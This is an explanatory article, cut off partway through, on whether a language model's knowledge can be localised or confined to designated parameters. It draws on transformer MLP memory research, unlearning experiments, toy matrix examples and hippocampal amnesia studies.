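# Whether a neural network's knowledge can be kept in a designated part of its parameters

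## What it means for knowledge to have a place in a network

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. What it has learned is stored in billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Given the words "Marie Curie was born in", a well-trained model continues with "Warsaw", even without a biography to read. The facts a model can produce from its weights alone are its parametric knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether the weights that make the model produce "Warsaw" rather than "Vienna" are confined to one part of the network, or could be.

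If a particular piece of knowledge were kept in a known part of a network, a developer could correct an outdated fact, or remove instructions for growing a pathogen, without changing the rest of the model. The brain gives some reason to think this is possible, because damage to the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, impairs some kinds of memory and spares others. Ordinary artificial networks look less promising. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare the hazardous and general knowledge in a trained model to two colours mixed in one glass of water in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*.

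### How a network comes to hold a fact

Training starts with random weights. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. No step assigns a fact to a location. If the next token is "Warsaw", any weight that could have improved that prediction moves, whichever part of the network it belongs to.

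Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Both read the vector at a token's position and add their result back onto it, so the vector becomes a running sum of the layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream.

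Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, so the vector at "Curie" can reflect that the preceding word was "Marie" and not "Pierre". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. In the 2017 design, it took a vector of 512 numbers, multiplied it by a matrix to get 2,048 intermediate values, set the negative ones to zero, and multiplied the result by another matrix to get back to 512. The units that carry the intermediate values are the layer's neurons.

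Most of the weights are in these MLP layers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues count 8d² weights in each MLP layer and 4d² in each attention layer, where d is the length of the vector. They interpret each neuron as a small memory with a key that matches certain inputs and a value that it adds to the output. Zhong, Xu and colleagues point out in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) that attention holds associations among the words of the current text, which the model discards afterwards, while the associations in an MLP layer persist from one text to the next.

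The search for parametric knowledge tends to start with the MLP layers, and one experiment supports starting there. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on facts it did not have. The model learned 94 per cent of them when only the MLP layers could change, but about 1 per cent when only the attention layers could.

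### Found there, put there, or built in

People who say that knowledge has a place in a network may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Localisation is the claim that, after ordinary training, a particular set of a network's parameters carries a given piece of knowledge, and that an investigator can find those parameters even though nobody chose them.

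Confinement means that the developer designates a region of the network in advance and arranges training so that learning a given kind of knowledge changes only the weights in that region. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking the gradient, so that text on the chosen subject has little or no effect on the weights elsewhere. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, wanted a bilingual model whose Spanish they could remove. They reserved 64 of the 2,048 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each block, then set the reserved weights to zero after training. The reserved neurons differed from the others only in how they were trained.

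A network can also be designed with a separate component for storing knowledge. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), by Cheng, Tian and colleagues, describes one such component, a memory table called Engram. A fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers, and the model fetches the learned vectors in those rows.

One of these claims can be true of a network while the others are false. It may be possible to locate facts in a model even if its developers did not confine them to any part of it. A model with a memory table may still store many facts in its shared weights (all the parameters outside the designated region), because those weights are trained on the same text as the table.

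"Protected" is an equally loose word. Sometimes it means that later training will not overwrite the knowledge. Networks tend to lose old material when they learn new material, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute its persistence to the practice of putting everything new into the weights of a single model. In work on dangerous knowledge, "protected" usually means that a developer can remove the knowledge without damaging the rest. Developers check this with a forget set, the data whose effect should go, and a retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. A stricter requirement is that the knowledge stays out even if somebody trains the model further. Removal that doesn't meet this requirement is of little use for a model whose weights anyone can download.

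Jin and colleagues show that a model can regain knowledge that appeared to have been removed. They took Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scored 83.2 per cent on a test of hazardous biology, and applied RMU, a common method of unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge). The score fell to 44.1 per cent, but rose back to 78.3 after ordinary further training on 250 million tokens. With their own method, which moves the knowledge into added modules and then deletes them, the score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 over the same training. Cloud and colleagues use the term robust unlearning only for models that lack the internal machinery for a task, not for those that merely do badly at it.

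### Two facts in four numbers

A very small memory illustrates most of these distinctions. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) traces it to Teuvo Kohonen's version from the early 1970s. Each fact consists of a key vector k for the subject and a value vector v for the answer. Storing a fact means multiplying the value (as a column) by the key (as a row) and adding the resulting matrix to the memory. With two facts stored, the memory is W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ. Recalling a fact means multiplying W by its key.

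Let Marie Curie have the key k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and her birthplace, Warsaw, the value v₁ = (1, 2). Let Pierre Curie have the key k₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and his birthplace, Paris, the value v₂ = (3, 1). Both keys have length 1, and they are perpendicular because their dot product k₁·k₂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

```
v₁k₁ᵀ = [ 0.6   0.8 ]    v₂k₂ᵀ = [ 2.4  -1.8 ]    W = [ 3  -1 ]
        [ 1.2   1.6 ]            [ 0.8  -0.6 ]        [ 2   1 ]
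```

Reading with Marie's key gives (3×0.6 − 1×0.8, 2×0.6 + 1×0.8) = (1, 2), which is exactly Warsaw. Pierre's key gives (3, 1), which is exactly Paris.

Both facts contribute to each of the four numbers in W. The 3 in the top left corner is 0.6 from Marie's fact plus 2.4 from Pierre's, so setting it to zero spoils both readings. Subtracting the whole matrix v₂k₂ᵀ, however, deletes Pierre's fact and leaves Marie's at exactly (1, 2). So a fact can have a definite, separable place as a pattern across all the weights, even though no individual weight stores it alone. Blocking Pierre's key before it reached W would also produce a reading of zero, but this would only conceal the fact, which would still be in W for anyone who lifted the block.

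All this depends on the keys being perpendicular. A network might well give the two Curies similar keys, since they shared a surname, a field and a laboratory. Keep Marie's key and change Pierre's to (1, 0), so that k₁·k₂ = 0.6. Marie's key now returns v₁ + 0.6v₂ = (2.8, 2.6), which is Warsaw with six-tenths of Paris added to it. In general, writing a new fact changes the reading for an old key by

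v_new × (k_new · k_old),

and deleting a fact by subtracting its matrix causes the same change with the sign reversed.

Training would normally correct an error like that. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) describes Kohonen's remedy, which is to choose the W that minimizes the total error over all the pairs. Here the W with top row (3, −1) and bottom row (1, 1.75) has no error, so both birthplaces read back correctly. But the facts now depend on each other. Subtracting v₂k₂ᵀ from this matrix changes Marie's reading from (1, 2) to (−0.8, 1.4), which is far from Warsaw.

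Somebody who knew both keys could do better by subtracting v₂uᵀ with u = (1, −0.75). This reduces the output for Pierre's key to zero and leaves Marie's fact unchanged, because u is perpendicular to her key. But a space of d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular keys, as *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) notes, so a memory with more facts must mix some of them. For random keys, Zhong and colleagues calculate that the ratio of interference to signal (in squared size) is roughly N/d, where N is the number of facts. The two are therefore about equally strong when there are as many facts as dimensions. Setting negative matches to zero, as the original MLP layer does, only halves the ratio.

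This toy has more to do with a real network than its size suggests. When gradient descent trains a linear layer (a single matrix multiplication), each step adds the product of an error signal and the layer's input, which is a matrix of the same form as vkᵀ. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) proves that the trained layer gives the same outputs as its starting weights plus a memory of every training input it received. A transformer stacks many such layers with nonlinear steps in between, and its keys change during training, so this arithmetic is at best a guide to how the whole network works.

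The similarity between a model's internal vectors for new and familiar places seems to be a fairly good guide to how much existing knowledge the model will lose when it learns about the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 invented places, each with a country, and varied how much the names resembled real ones. The names ranged from random identifiers to blends such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, with two conditions in between. Before this training, they measured the average similarity between the model's internal vectors for the invented places and those for real cities. Afterwards, they measured how far accuracy had dropped on facts the model already knew.

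| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Blends with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Blends with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Blends of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented places, the blends lowered the score by 39 points, while random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. The formula predicts this order but not the sizes of the losses.

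### One row per fact

Interference disappears if each fact has its own table row, addressed by the subject's exact name. The row for Marie Curie holds (1, 2) and the row for Pierre Curie holds (3, 1). Rewriting or erasing one row leaves the other unchanged, however much the two people have in common.

The table's disadvantage is that its rows share no information. The matrix with perpendicular keys still roughly works when a key is slightly wrong. The query (0.8, 0.6), which might come from a misspelt "Marie", returns 0.96 of Warsaw and 0.28 of Paris, whereas the table returns nothing unless somebody has added a row for the misspelling. Similarly, if people born in Warsaw usually speak Polish, overlapping keys can extend that pattern to a person the model has little data about, but the table needs a separate entry for each person. The same overlap that corrupts Marie's birthplace when two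 facts disagree helps a network generalise when they agree.

Separate rows also take up storage space and can require more computation. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) describes a system that stores a key and a value for every training example in a database that grows throughout training. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* judges that arrangement impractical for ordinary use. In a comparison in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), the computation a trained transformer needs per question depends only on its width, while the computation for a model with one written fact per memory rises with the number of facts.

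Engram looks up rows by address, but two different phrases can map to the same row. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a gate that weakens a retrieved vector when it does not fit the context.

### Where the four views part

Much of the disagreement about language models concerns how closely they resemble the table or the crowded matrix, and how closely they could be made to. Some researchers think ordinary training already stores facts in places that can be found, mainly the MLP layers. Others think facts overlap so widely that removing any part of the network to erase one fact would erase others too. Those who want to confine knowledge to chosen parameters can accept that ordinary training mixes everything and still think a different kind of training could avoid this. Another approach is to build a separate memory into the network and let the remaining weights specialise in computation.

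These views lead to different answers to four questions. The first is whether locating a fact shows an engineer where to change or erase it. The second is how much knowledge ends up outside a designated region, and whether further training can bring removed knowledge back. The third is whether a model can lose facts but keep the ability to reason with them. The fourth is whether a separate region protects old knowledge from new learning.

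## What the hippocampus does, and what the comparison supports

Researchers who want to give a neural network a separate memory often cite the hippocampus as a precedent. It lies on the inner side of each temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the temple. People with damage to it can lose the ability to form new memories but keep their intelligence and most of what they learned long ago. This is good evidence that the brain divides memory between regions, but weaker evidence for a region that stores facts permanently, because most long-held knowledge seems to survive without the hippocampus.

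### What H.M. lost and kept

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on a young man known as H.M., whose epilepsy had left him unable to work. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, going back 8 centimetres from their tips. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. no longer recognised the hospital staff and could not find his way to the bathroom. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report that half an hour after lunch he did not know he had eaten. Ten months after his family moved to another house on the same street, he had not learned the new address, though he remembered the old one perfectly.

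His reasoning was unharmed. In April 1955 he had an IQ of 112, up from 104 before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. He could hold a three-digit number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted him. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation, including that of a favourite uncle's death, but his early memories seemed vivid and intact.

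Nine other patients helped narrow down the cause. Memory suffered in every patient whose operation damaged the hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex on both sides. A woman who lost only the tissue in front of the hippocampus scored 125 on the memory scale, and a patient who lost the hippocampus on one side had no lasting impairment. But Scoville never removed the hippocampus alone, so damage to the tissue around it may have contributed to H.M.'s amnesia. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* notes that roughly the back half of his hippocampus remained, but nobody established whether it worked.

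With practice over three days, H.M. still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had tried it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* warns against concluding that skills need no factual knowledge, since H.M. received spoken instructions each time and followed them. Patients like him can also learn what a set of items has in common. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reviews experiments in which amnesic patients studied items generated by a hidden grammar, then judged as accurately as healthy people whether new items followed it.

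### Learning facts with a damaged hippocampus

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the memory of events a person has lived through, from semantic memory, the memory of facts, concepts and word meanings. A language model's parametric knowledge is more like semantic memory, so the comparison depends on whether people need the hippocampus to learn facts.

H.M. seemed to need the hippocampus to learn new words. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, recount an attempt to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Healthy people learned the words in about seven rounds on average. H.M. had learned none of them after 20 rounds, and the experimenters estimated that he would have needed 335.

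Children with hippocampal damage do much better. In developmental amnesia, a lack of oxygen around birth or in childhood shrinks the hippocampus on both sides. The first three patients, described in *Science* in 1997, forgot the events of daily life, yet they attended mainstream schools and acquired factual knowledge in the low average to average range. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, give results for 18 patients. Their mean IQ was 95 and their mean memory score 61, against 108 for matched controls, but they did very well on tests of vocabulary and of how objects relate to each other.

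One of these patients, Jon, regularly visited the laboratory by underground train. One day the station lift was broken and he climbed 171 steps. On arrival he said he had taken the lift, and when the researchers asked how he knew, he replied that he always did. He had learned the routine but had no memory of that morning.

Elward and Vargha-Khadem think a very young brain can reorganise itself so that semantic learning does not depend on the hippocampus. They contrast Jon with P.S., a woman who was 40 when her hippocampus was damaged. She still knew the words she had learned before the damage, but was worse than healthy people at learning new words and the names of newly famous people. However, Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin found the same split between memory for events and memory for facts in 11 patients, regardless of when in childhood the damage had occurred, so any period for reorganisation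 would have to be long.

The surviving tissue may also have helped. The patients' hippocampi were 28 to 62 per cent smaller than normal, so a good deal of tissue remained. A brain scan showed activity in Jon's hippocampus when he recalled the few events he could truly remember.

Duff and colleagues reject the idea that semantic memory is independent of the hippocampus. They argue that researchers first asked whether facts and events depend on it equally, then drifted into asking whether amnesic patients could learn any facts at all. Many patients can learn some, but slowly and rigidly. One patient needed 48 trials to learn material that healthy people learned in four. The childhood cases show that a person can build up a large store of facts with a badly damaged hippocampus, but not that a healthy adult learns facts without using it.

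### Losing facts but keeping events

If long-standing facts are stored outside the hippocampus, damage elsewhere should be able to destroy them. This seems to happen in semantic dementia, a disease in which part of the temporal lobe wastes away. *Semantic dementia* (Hodges, Patterson and colleagues, 1992) describes five patients who gradually lost the meanings of words and most of what they knew about animals and objects. Their grammar remained largely intact, and they still remembered day-to-day events relatively well.

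According to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, three early patients lost knowledge of the specific features of things before the general ones. A patient might still know that a canary is an animal after forgetting that it is yellow. Overlapping storage would produce this order, because many more animals share the connections that carry "can move" than share those that carry "is yellow". If each fact were stored separately, there would be no reason to expect this order.

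Semantic dementia is not the exact opposite of H.M.'s amnesia, because the hippocampus shrinks too, sometimes more than in Alzheimer's disease, as *Hemispheric asymmetries in hippocampal volume related to memory* points out. Some studies found that patients remember recent events better than distant ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in amnesia, but *Autobiographical memory in semantic dementia* reports that other studies did not.

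### Looking for the trace

According to *A little history goes a long way*, the prevailing view for much of the first half of the twentieth century, before H.M.'s operation, was that memory had no particular place in the brain. The psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes and then removed different parts of their cortex, the brain's outer layer, to look for the engram, the physical trace of the memory. His results suggested that the amount of damage mattered more than its location.

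H.M.'s case does not contradict Lashley's results, though it changed many minds. Lashley looked for where a rat stores a habit it has already learned, whereas H.M. had lost the ability to form new memories and kept most of his old ones. A rat can also learn a maze by sight, smell and touch at the same time, so damage to one area may leave it other ways of finding the route.

Experiments on mice later revealed memory traces that Lashley's method would have missed, because the cells involved lie scattered among others. In 2009 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues killed a small group of neurons in the amygdala that were especially likely to have helped store a fear memory. The mice lost the memory, but killing a similar number of random neurons did not erase it. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues gave mice shocks in one box and made the hippocampal neurons that were active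 at the time sensitive to light. When the researchers later shone light on those neurons in a different box, the mice froze in fear.

A memory in such cells can persist when ordinary cues no longer bring it back. In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave mice shocks in a box, then a drug that blocked the strengthening of connections between neurons. The mice no longer froze in the box, but shining light on the labelled cells still made them freeze. Unlearning can likewise hide a language model's knowledge without removing it.

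These experiments show that particular cells can be necessary for a memory or sufficient to trigger it. They don't show whether the cells contain the whole memory or activate the rest of it elsewhere in the brain.

### A slow learner and a fast one

The most influential explanation for this division of labour came from artificial networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to single digits. Once it had learned all these sums, they trained it to add two. It soon got the earlier sums wrong, and even its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which appeared in both sets, got worse at first. They called this catastrophic interference, though it is now more often called catastrophic forgetting.

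The matrix memory from the previous section shows both the problem and a solution. If it holds only Marie Curie's birthplace, Pierre's overlapping key, (1, 0), returns (0.6, 1.2) instead of (3, 1), an error of (2.4, −0.2). Because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6, fully correcting Pierre's reading also changes Marie's by 0.6 times that error, from the correct (1, 2) to (2.44, 1.88), which is badly wrong.

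Suppose the network is then trained on the two facts alternately. Correcting Marie's reading disturbs Pierre's by 0.6 times the correction, and correcting Pierre's disturbs Marie's by 0.6 times that second correction. Each round therefore reduces the error to 0.36 times its previous size.

| After | Marie's reading (should be 1, 2) |
|---|---|
| Learning Pierre's fact alone | (2.44, 1.88) |
| One round of practice on both | (1.52, 1.96) |
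| Two rounds | (1.19, 1.98) |
| Three rounds | (1.07, 1.99) |

Interleaved practice approaches the error-free matrix from the previous section, but it takes several rounds and requires repeating Marie's fact while the network learns Pierre's.

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain solves this problem with two complementary learning systems. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, learns slowly. The same connections store its knowledge and do its processing, and each experience changes many of them a little. Over many experiences, these small changes add up to general knowledge, such as how the spelling of words relates to their sound. A single experience changes the connections too little for the neocortex to recall an arbitrary combination, such as two unrelated words on a list.

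The hippocampus makes larger changes. It receives a compressed version of the activity across the cortex and strengthens the connections among the cells that respond to it. Later, part of that pattern of activity can reactivate the rest, and pathways back to the cortex then restore roughly the original activity there.

This reactivation also happens during rest and sleep. Each replay changes the cortex a little more, and replays of new memories alternate with other experiences, so the cortex gets the interleaved practice it needs. For this reason, McClelland and colleagues describe the hippocampus as a teacher of the cortex. Their example is a person at a family party who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon. Armstrong's words recur in every replay and eventually become a fact stored in the cortex. If the replays leave out the party, the person may remember the words but forget where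 they heard them.

The best evidence for this transfer comes from the timing of damage. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning performed no better than chance, but rats with later damage did much better. Monkeys had trouble remembering what they had learned two to four weeks before surgery, but not older material. In people, the memory loss can extend back 15 years or more. Something outside the hippocampus must have strengthened after learning. If the brain stored two copies from the start and the hippocampal copy faded faster, animals with no working hippocampus would never remember old material better than new.

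In 2016 Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory. They argued that replay can favour important experiences over common ones, and that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned. The revised theory therefore distinguishes less strictly between fast and slow learning than the original did.

### Separate codes and pointers

A fast learner needs some protection from interference, because it cannot rely on many rounds of practice. The hippocampus seems to get this protection from sparse activity, with only a small share of its cells responding to any one situation. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, note that hippocampal cells fire much more sparsely than neocortical ones, and that sparser activity reduces overlap between memories. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation and attribute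 much of it to the dentate gyrus, one of the first parts of the hippocampus to receive signals from the cortex.

If each memory activates a random set of cells, two memories share on average half of their active cells when half of all cells are active, but only 2 per cent when 2 per cent are active. If each code is scaled to length 1, that share is also the dot product that determines interference in the matrix memory, so at 2 per cent activity a new memory disturbs an old one by a fiftieth of its own strength instead of a half. Codes for similar experiences overlap more than random ones, but a higher firing threshold still reduces the overlap, because fewer cells respond strongly enough to both experiences.

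In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) compare the dentate gyrus to a hash function, a formula that turns very similar inputs into unrelated addresses. They stored 16,309 facts from Wikipedia, and looking up a fact by the hash of its subject and relation always worked. A neural associative memory got almost none right. Their conclusion that no increase in a model's capacity could overcome interference between similar keys goes too far, because their mathematical argument concerns a memory that adds each new fact without correcting the resulting errors. Repeated correction fixed both of the Curies' birthplaces. Their hash, like the table with one row per fact, also needs an exact query, while the hippocampus can recall a memory from a fragment of it. When they searched by similarity of meaning instead, accuracy fell to 45.7 per cent.

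The hippocampus may not need to store much content. In 1986 Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed that it works like a library index. During an experience, it records which parts of the cortex are active together. Reactivating that record reactivates the same parts, and the person remembers. On this indexing theory, the sights and sounds of an event are stored in the cortex, so destroying the index would make a recent memory unreachable but leave many of its components in place.

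This difference matters for anyone who uses the hippocampus as a model for removing knowledge. If a developer deleted a component that held only pointers, the knowledge itself would remain in the shared weights, where another prompt or further training might recover it.

### Whether old memories leave the hippocampus

Researchers still disagree about how far the transfer to the cortex goes. On the standard account, memories of both facts and events eventually become independent of the hippocampus. Multiple trace theory, which Steinvorth (2005) contrasts with the standard account, holds that only semantic memory, which includes facts, becomes independent, and that people always need the medial temporal lobe (the hippocampus and its surroundings) to relive an event, however old.

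At first, H.M. seemed to support the standard account, because his early memories appeared intact. When Steinvorth tested him decades later, he knew facts about his distant past but could not recount its events in normal detail. *The Hippocampus Remains Activated over the Long Term* likewise links truly episodic memories to continuing hippocampal activity. If this is right, some of what H.M. told his doctors about his boyhood may have been factual knowledge about his life, like Jon's knowledge that he always took the lift.

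The disagreement matters less for a store of facts, because both theories hold that facts come to depend mainly on the cortex. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* reaches the same conclusion from more recent evidence. Duff and colleagues disagree, because they think semantic memory is flexible and partly reconstructed with the help of the hippocampus. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a 2026 review, describes a broader move towards treating the two kinds of memory as interacting networks. But no current theory makes the hippocampus the only permanent store of what a person knows.

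### Parts of AI systems that resemble the hippocampus

The comparison therefore works best for components that record new information quickly. Two examples, neither of which changes the weights, are the model's context (the text it is currently reading) and a retrieval store (a collection of documents outside the network from which a program selects passages for the model to read).

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including McClelland, tested what such a store might add. The title refers to experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the rats later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water. Damage to the hippocampus impairs this kind of learning in some studies but not all.

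One experiment trained a transformer on 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. The training texts defined every codebook in full, but the encoding exercises for some codebooks never used certain entries. The model could recite the definitions from memory, and it could encode messages with the unused entries when the definition was in its context. Without the definition, its accuracy on those entries was close to zero. Likewise, a model that had learned "X contains Y" failed when asked what Y was part of, even though it could reverse the statement when it appeared in the context.

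The researchers then gave the model an oracle that always supplied at least one relevant training document, usually with some irrelevant ones. Accuracy rose sharply on both tests. But even with the right document, accuracy on the reversals was only about 12 per cent when no training texts stated a relation in both directions, which left the model little practice in using one statement to work out the other. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, retrieval helped, but the model still failed often. These results suggest that a fact stored in weights can be tied to the form in which the model learned it, and that the model can use the fact more flexibly when it rereads the original. They are weaker evidence about practical systems, which have to find the right document themselves.

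*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) applies the comparison to the context. Ordinary attention keeps an entry for every token. Linear attention saves memory by compressing everything read so far into one fixed-size matrix, which is subject to the same interference as the matrix of birthplaces. Cui treats this matrix as the cortex and adds a small cache of exact entries as the hippocampus.

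For each token, the model reads the matrix with the new key and computes the error e, which is the correct value minus the value the matrix returned. It then writes a share β of that error into the matrix. The cache in each layer keeps the 64 tokens with the largest β‖e‖, where ‖e‖ is the length of the error vector, so it tends to keep the tokens the matrix predicted worst. In the example of the Curies, Pierre's birthplace has an error of length 2.4 when it first arrives, while a repetition of Marie's has an error of zero and would not be cached.

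In a model with 340 million parameters, the cache lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 27.32 to 22.92 on Wikipedia text, compared with 26.88 for a standard transformer. The model also found isolated facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens much more reliably than the version without a cache, although it had trained on texts of about 2,000. A cache that kept the most recent tokens instead did worse on both measures. This is good evidence for combining a compressed memory with an exact one, but both memories are temporary. The "cortex" is a summary of the current text, so the experiment does not show where a trained model stores permanent facts.

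Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026), in *Episodic looking*, come closer to separating new learning from old. Their image classifier has a frozen long-term network and a short-term module that learns to adjust how the long-term network interprets each picture. Only a few units in the module's hidden layers are active at a time, which limits interference. The combination forgot less than the long-term network did when trained further on its own, but was slightly less accurate overall than other continual learning methods. The system has no replay, so nothing the short-term module learns reaches the long-term network.

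Dorovatas and colleagues propose a system with all three elements. A core model holds general knowledge and skills, working memory holds the current context, and long-term memory stores facts and experiences that the model can retrieve. From time to time, the system would replay stored memories and train the core model on what they have in common. This is a design, not an experiment, and they warn that if the long-term memory is itself a neural network that keeps learning, catastrophic forgetting may occur there instead.

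Other components resemble the hippocampus less. DeepSeek's memory table, despite the name Engram, acquires its contents gradually during training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the rest of the model stays frozen. It is a separate part, but the facts stored in it can overlap as they do in other weights.

| Component | How it acquires a fact | Are similar facts kept apart? | Is there replay into the main weights? |
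|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus (standard account) | After one or a few experiences | Largely, through sparse codes | Yes, into the cortex |
| Context | On reading it | Yes, with ordinary attention | No |
| Retrieval store | When somebody adds a document | Yes | Only if a developer trains on it |
| Cui's exact cache | On reading it | Yes | No |
| Memory table | Gradually, in training | Mostly, though phrases can share a row | No |
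| Adapter | Gradually, in training | No | No |

The closest parallel in the brain to a permanent store of facts is the part of the temporal lobe that wastes away in semantic dementia. Damage there removes facts and spares other abilities, including grammar and perception. But the patients Hodges and colleagues studied lost knowledge of both living things and man-made objects, and the loss spread gradually from specific details to general ones. A developer who wants to remove virology and keep the rest of biology needs a much finer division of knowledge.

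## The case that trained networks already keep facts in findable places

Semantic dementia removes broad areas of knowledge, but some researchers think that ordinary training divides a language model's knowledge much more finely, down to single facts. Their evidence comes from interfering with trained models. Switching off a few neurons makes an answer less likely, restoring one internal vector in a disrupted model brings the answer back, and rewriting one matrix changes the answer. Most of the founding experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used small models. Later work on larger models supports parts of the case and complicates others.

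### What a single neuron responds to

The idea of an MLP layer as a memory with keys and values can be written as

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the vector at a token's position, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i, and f sets negative numbers to zero. The keys make up the layer's first matrix and the values its second.

To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia and picked 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training fragments that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by the fragments and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to text about military bases, and one in the last to text about television shows. Lower layers mostly matched wording, and upper layers more often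 matched topics.

Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix shows which words it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", and 92 per cent of the 50 fragments that activated it most continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". Such close matches were unusual. In the upper layers, the word a value promoted most matched the next word of the fragment that most activated its neuron only about 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance.

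None of these patterns is a fact about the world, and a layer's output usually combines many neurons. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. The experiment makes it plausible that MLP layers store facts, but a given fact might depend on anywhere from four neurons to four hundred.

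### Neurons for the capital of Ireland

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised its activity from zero to its usual level ā in 20 steps. At each step they computed how strongly the probability p of "Dublin" depended on the neuron's activity a. The attribution score is

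Attr = (ā/20) × Σ ∂p/∂a, summed over the 20 steps,

which is roughly the amount of probability that the neuron contributes.

To filter out neurons that scored highly because of a prompt's wording, Dai and colleagues repeated the procedure with about nine differently worded prompts per fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly in most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, which is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is better evidence, since two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

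Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being very active lowered the probability by 1.5 per cent. To erase a whole category of facts, Dai and colleagues zeroed the values of the 20 neurons most often linked to facts about birthplaces. The model's perplexity on birthplaces doubled, while its perplexity on other kinds of fact rose by 1 per cent.

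A handful of neurons can have a fairly specific influence on a model's recall of a fact. But zeroing them leaves about 70 per cent of the correct answer's probability, so they can hardly be the only place the fact is stored. When the researchers tried to replace facts by rewriting the values of about four neurons, the new answer became the model's first choice in 34 per cent of cases. Most of the neurons they found were in BERT's top layers, and *Darkness Visible* (2026) finds that the last MLP layer of another model mainly corrects predictions and does little to retrieve facts.

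### Tracing "Seattle" through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method that searches through layers and token positions. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle".

1. In the first run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every token after every layer.
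2. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but put one saved vector back, at one token and one layer. The model then continues from there without further interference.

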